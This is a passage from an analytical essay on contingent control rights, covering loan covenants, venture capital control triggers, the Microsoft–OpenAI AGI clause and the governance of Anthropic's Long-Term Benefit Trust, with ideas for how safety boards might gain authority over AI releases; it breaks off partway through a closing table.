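A fall in investment can be good or bad for a company, as Chava and Roberts warn. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 in cash and owes its lender 100 next year. It can keep the cash or spend 40 of it on a project that is equally likely to succeed or fail. A good project pays 100 if it succeeds and a bad one pays 70, and both pay nothing if they fail.

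| Choice | Company's money next year | Lender expects | Owners expect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cash | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Good project | 160 or 60 | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Bad project | 130 or 60 | 80 | 15 | 95 |

The owners want either project because the lender bears most of the loss if it fails. The lender wants neither because it can never get back more than the 100 it is owed. If the lender blocks all spending, it prevents a loss of 5 in one case and destroys a gain of 10 in the other. A researcher would see the same fall in investment in both cases.

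Bargaining can allow the good project to go ahead while still blocking the bad one. The lender could allow the good project if the company agreed to repay 140 when it succeeds. The lender would then expect (140 + 60)/2 = 100, the same as if the company kept the cash, and the owners would expect 10. No such deal is possible for the bad project, because even if the lender took everything, it would expect only (130 + 60)/2 = 95. So when a lender charges a higher interest rate after a breach, it may be doing so in exchange for allowing a worthwhile investment.

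The main evidence that lenders improve companies comes from Nini and colleagues. Operating cash flow fell for five quarters before a breach, then rose at an annual rate of 5% of assets over the next three quarters. Share prices fell on average in the month when a company first reported a breach, but afterwards shareholders earned about 5% a year more than they would have on shares of similar risk. The researchers conclude that lenders who protect their own money can also help shareholders. In Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge*, an article about the study, Sufi adds that lenders may do a good job even when the board is incompetent.

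Companies breach covenants when their results are unusually bad, and such results often improve on their own. Nini and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it did not explain the recovery. The share price evidence is harder to interpret. If investors had expected lenders to help, they should have bid prices up when they heard about the breach. Either investors were slow to notice the benefit or the comparison understated the risk of these shares.

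Three quarters of better cash flow also cannot show whether a company gave up something that would have been worth more later. Lenders told Chava and Roberts that they sometimes steer borrowers away from growth and towards steady short-term income, as one would expect from the lender's position in the example. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that lenders change what companies do, but weaker that the changes make companies more valuable.

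Covenants also matter before any breach, because some borrowers might get a smaller loan, or none, if the lender had no way to step in. In Adler's (2025) model of the economy, in *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment*, covenants raise total investment by 4.7% compared with having none, even though companies bear costs in trying to avoid breaches. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that covenants aren't necessarily harmful just because investment falls when companies breach them.

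### Rules that leave the borrower in charge

The studies above concern maintenance covenants. Incurrence covenants, which act as fixed rules, work differently. Suppose two companies each have a debt limit of five times annual earnings, and a sharp fall in earnings puts both over it. The company with a maintenance covenant breaches it at the next quarterly test and has to negotiate. The company with an incurrence covenant is not in breach, but it may not take actions such as paying dividends, borrowing more or buying another company while it is over the limit.

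Bräuning and colleagues compared the two using loans made from 2017 to 2019, which they followed to the end of 2020. Since commercial databases had few details of incurrence covenants, they read the contracts of 221 loans themselves and took the rest of their 277 from existing data. Using the same kind of comparison around the threshold as Chava and Roberts, they found the following changes:

| After the company crosses the threshold | Maintenance covenant | Incurrence covenant |
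|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Managers, under threat from the lender | Managers, within fixed limits |
| Investment rate | Down 1 percentage point | Down 1.83 percentage points |
| Debt as a share of assets | Down 1.89 percentage points | Down 1.64 percentage points |

So a fixed rule reduced debt about as much as a lender's threat did, and reduced investment more. The larger fall in investment fits the objection that rules stop good projects along with bad ones, but it might also mean that the parties chose the right actions to forbid. The researchers could not tell which. The two kinds of loan also tend to go to different companies, and the period includes the pandemic, although the main findings held in earlier data.

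About 40% of the loans had both kinds of covenant, usually with the fixed rule taking effect first. Across the whole sample, restrictions began on average when debt reached 3.6 times earnings, and lenders could threaten to demand repayment when it reached 4.4 times. Companies that crossed both thresholds took almost a year on average to get from the first to the second. The parties had agreed on a few sensible limits for the early stage of trouble and left the harder decisions to negotiation.

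### Why so many loans dropped the repayment threat

Leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt, have mostly moved to incurrence covenants. The industry calls such loans covenant-lite. Bräuning and colleagues report that covenant-lite loans made up 17% of outstanding leveraged loans in 2007 and more than 86% by the third quarter of 2021. LCD, a company that collects data on these loans, put their share of new lending above 90% in its market review for the last quarter of 2022.

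Lenders gave up control just where borrowers are riskiest, which seems strange if control is valuable to them. One explanation is that they accepted worse protection because borrowers could demand it. Janet Yellen, a former head of the US central bank, said in 2019 that weaker covenants worried her. However, the study found that the fixed rules had large effects, which is evidence against the idea that these loans leave lenders unprotected.

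The researchers' explanation is that control had become too hard to use. A bank that holds a whole loan can negotiate with the borrower on its own, but leveraged loans mostly go to investment funds and other institutions. Loans below $500 million started with an average of 32 such lenders, and larger loans with 68. These lenders may disagree about whether to waive a breach, which could lead to an unnecessary liquidation, whereas a fixed rule applies without their agreement.

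Many covenant-lite borrowers also have a separate credit line that still carries a maintenance covenant. In 18% of the loans that Bräuning and colleagues studied, the covenant covered only part of the lending, typically the credit line. The control right has become less common, but it has not disappeared even among these borrowers. Its decline suggests that control is worth much less when dozens of parties with different interests have to exercise it together, though it may still be valuable to a single party that can act quickly.

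### What an AI trigger could take from loan covenants

The most useful lesson for a safety board that gains authority over a release is that a narrow power can have wide effects. A lender can demand only repayment, yet it uses that power to get changes in spending, reporting and sometimes management. A board that can only refuse a release could similarly ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or a smaller group of users in return for approval. It would not need the right to run the company. But a large board whose members all had to agree might struggle to use its power, like the lenders of leveraged loans.

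An AI developer could also use two thresholds, as some loans do. At a lower level of capability, a fixed rule might forbid a few clearly dangerous actions, such as publishing the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). At a higher level, the board would take over the decision on release. That way, the board wouldn't have to decide cases where everyone already agrees on the answer.

A lender has power over a borrower in breach because it can demand repayment of money that the borrower often can't replace. A safety board has lent nothing, so its leverage depends entirely on the developer needing its approval. If the developer's leadership can replace the board, or have a more lenient one approve the model, it can escape the board's control as a borrower could by finding a new lender, which most borrowers in breach cannot do.

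Unlike a safety board, a bank also loses money if it is too lenient or too strict. It may not get its loan back if it waives too many violations, and it may push a good customer into bankruptcy if it demands repayment from a sound company.

A bank can charge a higher interest rate for accepting a risk, but a safety board must not sell its approval, so the conditions it attaches to a waiver should reduce the danger. The board has to set those conditions before the developer releases the weights, because a developer can resume a delayed investment but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

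Researchers probably won't be able to study AI waivers the way economists have studied loans. Chava and Roberts had more than 2,000 quarterly observations close to a threshold, but only a handful of developers build the most capable models, and each releases a few a year. Outsiders would therefore have to judge each waiver by the reasons for it. Many borrowers disclose only that they got a waiver, so a clause for an AI developer should require the board to publish the waiver's conditions as well.

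## Which rights move in venture capital contracts

When a borrower breaches a loan covenant, the lender gains the right to demand repayment and has to bargain for anything else it wants. Venture capital contracts list the investors' rights separately, and each right can have its own trigger. An investor may gain votes without gaining board seats, or give up a veto and keep her full share of the company's value.

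Voting rights cover shareholder decisions, such as electing directors or approving a large acquisition. Board seats carry the power to hire and fire the chief executive. A veto, called a "protective provision" in these contracts, lets investors block a listed action, such as a sale of the company. Liquidation rights put investors ahead of the founders if the company closes or sells cheaply, and redemption rights let investors demand that the company buy back their shares. Cash-flow rights apply to whatever value is left.

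In 204 of the 213 financing rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors held convertible preferred stock, which carries special rights until it converts into ordinary shares. A few rounds divided rights in a similar way using several classes of ordinary shares, so a drafter can infer little about those rights from the name of the security.

### Triggers for each right

Kaplan and Stromberg got their contracts from 14 venture capital firms they already knew, which were probably better than average. Most of the contracts date from 1996 to early 1999. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each right depended on each kind of trigger.

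| Right | Financial results | Other milestones, such as a patent | A required step, such as hiring an executive | A missed dividend or buy-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Votes | 5.6 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Board seats | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 19.2 |
| Forcing a sale | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Size of liquidation claim or dividend | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Redemption | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
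| Release of promised money | 4.2 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 0 |

Board seats carry the broadest powers, and the parties agreed to transfer them almost only after a missed payment, which is easy to prove. They used milestones that require more judgement mainly to divide shares or release money. Ewens and Malenko (2020), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, regard a missed payment as only a borderline measure of performance. Investors also partly control whether a payment is missed, because a company can't miss a buy-back payment until they ask for one.

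The clauses vary more than the table suggests. In one contract, investors would gain three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a set figure. In another, they would gain a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. A third let the founder veto any sale of the company for three years, as long as revenue and pre-tax profit reached at least 80% of the business plan. If the company missed that target, he would lose only the veto.

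The same event can also move a large right or a small one. When a company failed to buy back its shares, one contract let the investors elect most of the board, while another only let them choose an investment banker to help sell the business. A third raised the dividend the company owed them. Some contracts separated votes from money, so that a founder dismissed for misconduct lost the votes on his shares but kept their value.

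Holding back money can work like a control right. In about 15% of rounds, investors promised a sum but paid part of it only after the company had met a condition, such as finishing clinical tests. In two rounds they paid 5% at the start, so they could have closed the company by withholding the rest, even without a board seat.

Triggers that are hard to verify, such as product milestones, were more common where investors already had most of the control. Kaplan and Stromberg offer two explanations. Investors may accept a vague milestone only if they will judge whether the company has met it, or founders who have given up control may want some written conditions to limit how investors use it. The first explanation should worry anyone writing a clause for AI, because a capability test can leave plenty of room for argument. If the contract does not name a judge, whoever has control when the result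 arrives will probably decide whether the condition has been met.

### Control that moves both ways

Investors gain power under these contracts when a company does badly. The share of rounds in which they have a board majority would rise from 25% to 36% after the bad outcomes named in the contracts. They would have a voting majority in 53% of rounds if the founders met every condition, and in 69% if the founders met none.

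The investors give back their extra control rights when their shares convert at a successful stock market listing, but they keep their ordinary votes and their share of the value. The listing price typically has to be at least three times the original price, which would give them a return of about 31% a year over four years. Kaplan and Stromberg found no contract in which conversion depended on profits or sales.

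Founders usually lose control after a missed payment and regain it after a stock market listing. Neither event requires anyone to grade the company's performance. That is probably a large part of their appeal, since both sides know in advance what evidence will decide whether control moves.

Founders can't fully rely on getting rights back, however. In about 30% of later rounds, the parties changed a right from an earlier contract. They most often changed the price at which the investors' shares would convert, usually by raising it. A company that needs more money has little power to insist on the old price.

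Kaplan, Martel and Strömberg (2007), in *How do legal differences and experience affect financial contracts?*, studied 145 investments in 23 countries outside the United States. These contracts split rights less finely than American ones, gave investors weaker control rights and used fewer contingent terms. Differences in law explain some of this, but experienced investors used American-style terms almost everywhere, and the legal system mattered little once the researchers controlled for experience.

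They also checked which investment firms were still in business in March 2005. One of the 38 firms that had used only convertible preferred stock had failed, compared with 41% of the 31 that had used only ordinary shares. The difference remained after they controlled for experience, but better firms may choose both better contracts and better companies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these clauses can work under many legal systems than that they keep investors in business. But many of the countries had good courts, and Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar concluded from private equity deals in developing countries that weak enforcement limits what parties can write into their contracts.

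### The director with the deciding vote

Ewens and Malenko explain that investors who lack a board majority may be able to veto a sale of the company, but they cannot launch one or replace the chief executive. These investors have sometimes given up part of their own proceeds to win other directors' support for a sale.

Often neither the founders nor the investors have a majority of board seats, and an independent director, who works for neither, decides when they disagree. Ewens and Malenko tracked the boards of 7,780 American startups from 2002 to 2017, using the forms that companies file when they raise private money, commercial data and their own searches. After the second financing round, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director.

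At the first round, founders and other executives controlled just under half of the boards and investors controlled a fifth. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62%. Control was usually shared before it passed to investors. When executives lost control between one financing year and the next, the board became shared 71% of the time. When control of a shared board changed, investors gained it 85% of the time.

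Ewens and Malenko build on a theory by the law professor Brian Broughman to explain why investors and founders would both accept an independent director with the deciding vote. The theory allows more than two possible decisions. An investor may want to take a company public too early, because she needs to show results before raising her next fund. The founder may want to wait too long, because he dislikes the pressure of public markets. If either has control, the company may go public too early or too late. An independent director can choose a date in between, and she needs only to be less biased than the other two.

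The evidence fits this fairly well. Boards were 19% more likely to give an independent director the deciding vote when one of the first investors had an unusual record of replacing chief executives. They were less likely to do so when the investors had backed the same founder before. Both results suggest the parties add a neutral vote when they expect to disagree.

It is less certain how neutral these directors are. About 20% of them at the first round, and 30% at the fourth, had past professional connections to someone on the board, mostly to investors. If connected directors always sided with their connections, investors would control another 10% to 13% of the boards that looked shared. Directors legally owe duties to the company as a whole, which should help, but a drafter who relies on a deciding vote should check for such ties before each appointment.

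### A model of control in layers

In Aghion and Bolton's model, one party has all the control, and a signal can transfer it to the other. In *Financial contracts and contingent control rights*, Vauhkonen (2003) sought to explain the finer divisions of control that Kaplan and Stromberg had found. A model in which control shifts continuously would be hard to solve, so he used three levels of control. The investor decides after a bad signal, the entrepreneur decides after a good one, and they share control after a signal in between.

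A coin toss again settles disagreements in the shared layer, so the entrepreneur has to propose something the investor can accept. Vauhkonen finds that, under mild conditions, the three layers do better than the alternatives for projects of intermediate cost.

The order of the layers matches what Ewens and Malenko later found on startup boards, but the cause differs. In the model, a signal shifts control under an existing contract, whereas most changes on actual boards came when the company raised more money and the parties agreed new terms. Many of the companies in which investors took control had done well enough to raise a third or fourth round. The rule that investors gain control after poor results therefore describes the contract clauses better than it describes the usual history of a startup.

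The model also includes only one decision. It gives each party a probability of making that decision, whereas real contracts assign different decisions to different parties. The model therefore supports having a middle stage, but a drafter cannot use it to determine which right should move first.

### How well the theories fit

Aghion and Bolton's central prediction, that founders give up control because they need money, holds up well. In 2006, Amazon began renting out computing power, so new internet companies no longer had to buy their own servers. Ewens and Malenko compared the industries that benefited most with other industries, before and after the change. In those that benefited most, founder control after the first main funding round rose by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 36%, and investor control fell by 7.3 points, from a base of 29%.

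The results hardly changed when the researchers looked only at boards with at least one investor on them, which suggests that the results weren't simply due to investors spreading their money over more companies and having less time for boards. Over a longer period, as private money became easier to find, the share of boards that investors controlled after a second round fell from 60% for companies first funded in 2003 to about 25% for those first funded in 2013.

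The theory is less helpful in explaining contracts with founders who know more than their investors. Kaplan and Stromberg found that investors were almost 30 percentage points more likely to have a permanent voting majority in companies with no revenue yet, where outsiders know least, although one might expect the better-informed person to keep control. Investors were about 20 points less likely to have one when the founder had already built a successful company.

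Dessein (2004), in *Information and Control in Ventures & Alliances*, explains this by treating the offer of control as a signal. A founder who knows that his project is good expects later news to be good too, so giving an investor the right to step in is less risky for him than for a founder who knows that his project is bad.

In this illustration, half of all founders have a project that succeeds 80% of the time and pays 100 when it does. The other half know that theirs will fail. An investor cannot tell them apart and must put in 36. Each founder commits resources worth 15 and gets a private benefit of 50 if his project goes ahead as planned. The investor could restructure the project instead, which would give her 33 and the founder nothing. Before anyone decides, both see a progress report that is right 90% of the time.

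If founders keep control, only 40% of projects succeed, so the investor needs 90 out of every 100 to recover her 36. A founder with a good project then expects 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58, before subtracting his 15.

If the founder offers the investor control, she will restructure after a bad report. He cannot pay her not to, because even the whole 100 would then be worth only 31 to her on average. A good project gets a bad report 26% of the time, and a bad project gets one 90% of the time. A founder with a bad project would therefore expect a private benefit of only 5, less than the 15 he has to commit, so he stays away. The investor can infer from the offer of control that the project is good, and she can break even on about 38 out of every 100. The founder with the good project now expects about 82, even though he may lose the project.

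In Dessein's full model, a good founder gives up only as much control as he needs to keep bad founders out. Making the transfer depend on performance also helps him, because the investor then steps in by mistake less often. Investors also trust a founder who has offered them control, so they may interfere less even though they have more power to do so.

Dessein's account fits the differences between companies better than Aghion and Bolton's does, though the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Kaplan and Stromberg read the same results as support for Aghion and Bolton, arguing that an uncertain project leads to more conflicts and the investor needs control in more of them to get her money back. Dessein's account fits less well with how startup boards change over time, because founders most often have control in the first rounds, when they have the most information that investors lack. But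 investors have also put in less money by then, and the company depends more on the founder, so comparing early and late rounds is not a clean test. Dessein's account is probably most useful for comparing companies at a similar stage.

An AI developer's willingness to accept outside control may also indicate how confident its leaders are that its models are safe. Leaders with good evidence of safety should have little to lose by giving a safety board a veto, so their refusal would be a bad sign. But accepting a veto is informative only if the board gets its own information and is willing to say no. Even then, leaders who sincerely but wrongly believe their models are safe would accept the veto just as readily.

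### Starting with a smaller right

A capability threshold does not have to pass all of deployment authority at once. Venture investors seldom let a product milestone decide who runs the company, but they do let it release money or move some votes. A drafter who has only a rough capability test could likewise use it to move a small right and ask for stronger evidence before moving a larger one. In this illustration, the rights of a hypothetical safety board grow in three steps:

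| Trigger | Right the board gains | What the leadership keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores within an agreed margin of the threshold | To see all test results and order an outside test | Every decision about release |
| The model reaches the threshold | To veto its public release | The choice of what to propose instead |
| The model reaches the threshold and an outside tester finds that its safeguards fail | To decide on release, restrict users or withdraw the model | Hiring, budgets and all other models |

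A false alarm at the first step leads only to one extra test, so the parties can set that trigger low. The first step also lets the board learn about the model before it has to make any decisions about it. At the second step, the board can stop a release but, like an investor with a veto, cannot initiate action. For example, it could not order the withdrawal of a model already in use, so the third step has to name that power explicitly.

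A board that can only veto may also have to choose between a full release and none when a release to a few vetted users would be best. The clause could require the leadership to propose at least one limited release after a veto and, if the two sides still disagree, let a member with no ties to either decide.

Transferring rights in separate steps creates more triggers to argue about, and leaders who see the second trigger coming may rush out a release before it. A new model might also cross every threshold in a single training run. The clause should therefore suspend release during testing and give the board all the rights that a result triggers at once, even if the model skipped the earlier steps.

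## Control clauses that AI companies have written

AI companies have written a few clauses in which an event changes who holds a right. Under a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most paid work better than people. The two companies later replaced most of this condition with dates. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic never made its board seats depend on how capable AI became.

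### Microsoft's licence until AGI

In July 2019, OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power. It thought building a product would mean changing its focus, so it planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through OpenAI's announcements and explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would have become void if OpenAI achieved AGI.

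A licence like this gives its holder some control, because the holder can decide what to build with the technology and whom to sell it to. The clause would have taken those decisions away from Microsoft, but it would not have changed who decided whether a new OpenAI model was safe to release.

Venture investors' special rights similarly lapse when a company successfully lists on a stock market, but anyone can look up a listing's date and price. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and reasonable people could disagree for years about whether a system meets that description.

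The parties later agreed on a financial test for AGI, according to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, and the report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

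The test concerned the ability to earn profits, which is a forecast, so it is harder to verify than it looks, even though it uses a profit figure instead of a comparison with human workers. If, for example, a new system earned $5 billion in its first year, OpenAI could argue that it would earn a total of $100 billion within 20 years even without growth. Microsoft could reply that rivals would copy the system within three years. A court would then have to choose between two predictions, even if an accountant had confirmed the $5 billion.

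The number measured whether investors could expect their full return, rather than what the word AGI suggests. An expected full return is a sensible point to end an investor's privileges, but it would be a poor trigger for a safety board, since a model could help someone build a weapon without earning anything.

### From an expert panel to fixed dates

OpenAI was the party that would declare AGI, and it was also the party that would gain from the declaration. Microsoft therefore had reason to want a check. In a new agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. The companies also narrowed what the panel's verdict could change, and six months later they agreed on terms that mostly did without it:

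| Right | October 2025 terms | Terms of 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology | Until AGI | The licence became non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not among the terms Willison quotes |
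| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Even under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would have lost much less from a verdict that AGI had arrived than under the original clause. The verdict would have ended its research licence, which covered the methods OpenAI used to develop models, but Microsoft would have kept its separate rights to model weights, model architecture and the code for running models.

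Neither company has fully explained its motives, but they can be inferred from what each gained. Microsoft no longer risked losing the models just when they became most valuable. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, subject to limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

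OpenAI got Microsoft's support for turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI could also develop some products with other companies and publish the weights of certain models.

In the April 2026 terms, the two companies again traded concessions. OpenAI became free to license its technology to others, and the cap limited what it would owe Microsoft. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI could no longer end them early.

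Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause and notes that The Verge came to the same conclusion. They are probably right about the main commercial rights, but this is commentators' interpretation of the terms. Two months earlier, the companies said jointly that their definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, and the April terms Willison quotes do not mention the research licence.

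The panel could reject a declaration, but it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one. That was tolerable in this contract because OpenAI had a financial reason to make a declaration. In a safety clause, the developer's leadership would have a reason not to, since it would lose control by doing so. If only the leadership could start the process, an expert panel might never have a declaration to verify. An outside tester, or the party that stands to gain control, should therefore be able to start it too.

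### Why Anthropic created the Trust

Anthropic's clause concerns who elects the directors, and its stated purpose is to protect people outside the company. When Anthropic described the Trust publicly in 2023, it reasoned that customers and suppliers can negotiate terms with a company, but the general public has no contract through which to charge it for the risks it creates. It also reasoned that directors have strong reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first, because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them.

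Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could lawfully weigh the public interest when deciding, for instance, whether to deploy an AI system. But the company thought that permission was not enough, because only stockholders could hold directors to account for how they used it. The Trust was meant to make directors accountable to people other than stockholders. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect some of the directors and can remove them.

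Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and deal with rarer, larger matters, such as making sure that leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first. The company's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

### A trigger of money and time

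Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, for the Trust at the close of the company's Series C funding round. The number of directors the Trust could elect grew in stages. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, the Trust would gain the right to elect a board majority on 24 May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. The structure was an experiment, and a gradual start left room to correct mistakes. The company also believed that a young firm works best with few people to consult, but needs more checks as it grows and affects more outsiders.

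Money raised is a reasonable proxy for a company's size, and it is easy to prove. In ordinary venture capital, founders give control to the investors who supply the money, but here the investors' money triggered a transfer of control to trustees who had supplied none.

The funding condition was almost certainly met before the fixed date. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (by the pseudonymous writer loops, 2026) describes the certificate in force in early October 2026, which already gave the Trust four of seven seats, more than seven months before that date. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, far more than the $6 billion threshold. A drafter who sets a threshold in dollars should expect a fast-growing company to exceed it quickly.

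The Trust has not always held the board majority it has the right to appoint. Its appointees seem to have first filled four seats in the spring of 2026, when Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Jay Kreps and Vas Narasimhan were all directors. Kreps resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October.

During those months the board had three directors from the Trust and three elected by other stockholders. According to loops, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. So if the board had split evenly between the two groups, Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, would have decided. A clause that gives a safety body board seats should also specify what happens while one is empty. It could, for example, let the remaining appointees cast the missing vote.

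### The share structure at the listing

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they were due to start trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. Anthropic announced on 20 November that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion. The listing came with a new set of share classes, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes. (An S-1 is the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.)

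| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders set up | 50.1% of votes on general matters | None |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

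The Class F and Class T shares separate control from money more completely than most venture contracts do, since they carry a great deal of power but no claim on profits. Their powers hardly overlap, because the Trust has no vote on general shareholder matters and Founder LLC has no vote on Class T directors.

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. As Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains from the final prospectus, its weight adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If holders of all the other shares together have A votes, the Class F share has

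A × 50.1 ÷ 49.9,

or slightly more than A. Anthropic can issue as many new shares as it likes without diluting the founders' majority.

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four can normally decide how to cast the Class F share, though some decisions need more votes. Dario Amodei therefore cannot direct the share alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share is generally cast the way Class A holders voted.

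The founders also vote their own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that these shares would give each founder about 1.6% of the total voting power after the listing. Together the seven would have about 11%, so if they all voted alike, they would control roughly 61% of the votes on general matters.

Anthropic explains the founders' majority by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The majority shields the company from investors who might want it to take more risks, and it also requires outsiders to trust the founders' judgment on general matters.

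### The seventh director

Accounts of the listing differ on how many directors the Trust can choose. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (NPR, 2026) and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) both report that the Trust appoints four of the seven directors. According to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, the Trust and the shareholders each elect three directors, and the Trust nominates the seventh. However, the Trust cannot appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the Associated Press expects the founders to control.

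The accounts are consistent if the Trust holds the seventh seat subject to a condition. Anthropic's filing is compatible with this, since it states that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, also describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. The Associated Press version is therefore probably the accurate one, and the shorter accounts leave out the condition.

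The condition matters because the Trust has only three seats of its own. With a fourth, it could replace a majority of the board whenever it lost confidence in the company's leaders. Instead, it needs the support of the seventh director, whom it can replace only if the committee agrees. This gives the seventh director the deciding vote, like the independent director on many startup boards. Anyone who wants the seat has to be acceptable to both the founders and the Trust, which may rule out the candidates most willing to stop a release.

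Because the Trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. A Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee. The exemption has thus let her help decide who fills one of the Trust's seats.

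### When the founders leave

The founders' voting power is itself a contingent control right because it ends if too few eligible founders remain. Libnanews reports that the trigger is having fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it, so the whole process takes at least 540 days. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

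Five of the seven founders would have to leave or become ineligible before the countdown began. Until then, the remaining founders would keep the 50.1% of the votes. If three remained, any two would normally form a majority and direct more than half the votes, although each held only about 3% of the Class A stock just after the listing.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders vote on general matters and fill the board seats that do not belong to the Trust. The Trust keeps its seats if its Class T share is still in place. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of the directors each year. Companies have often used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers.

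Thezvi concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That seems likely if nobody has dissolved the Trust by then, but the founders could take decades to leave, and the most dangerous decisions about AI may come sooner. A founder's departure is easy to prove but unrelated to what the company's models can do.

### Can the founders override the Trust?

Critics doubted the independence of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without asking the trustees. Anthropic had never hidden this provision, which it called a "failsafe" and said was needed because a new kind of institution rarely works perfectly at first.

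Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the Trust's designers, adds that the supermajority required for changes would grow over time, because experience would make changes less necessary and more powerful technology would make it more important to bind the company. This feature is clever because the Trust, which began weak and easy to amend, was supposed to become harder to amend as it grew stronger.

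NPR reports that, under the terms at the listing, dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. An outside investor who bought every share on the market could not dissolve it if a single founder objected. The rule therefore protects the Trust well against shareholders, but less well against the founders.

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model for more testing, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Thezvi also finds that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help. NPR reports that the employees' combined stake is an estimated $232 billion, about $44 million per person on average, so they would lose a lot of money if a delay hurt the share price.

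However, getting seven people to agree to abolish a safety body during a safety dispute would be hard, and the public would notice. The founders could limit the Trust less visibly through the seventh seat. They would not need unanimity or a shareholder vote, only a nominating committee that kept refusing candidates or protected a friendly director. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press a related warning that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority of directors.

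Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the Trust's design is partly "a gamble" on the trustees' character. He noted that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission but also raises questions about independence. Thezvi thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, with little focus on AI safety.

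The Trust's record is not yet enough to settle the argument. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trustees and founders helped Anthropic delay the release of its Mythos model for several months in 2026. But Anthropic thought it was ahead of its competitors at the time, so it had relatively little to lose by waiting. The Trust would face a harder test if the trustees wanted to delay a release, the founders did not, and a rival was about to release something similar.

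### What each trigger measures

The clauses use very different triggers, and those that depend on capability are the hardest to check:

| Clause | Trigger | Who can tell whether it has happened | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 2023 AGI definition | Ability to earn about $100 billion | OpenAI declares it, and Microsoft may dispute it | Microsoft's rights to the technology end |
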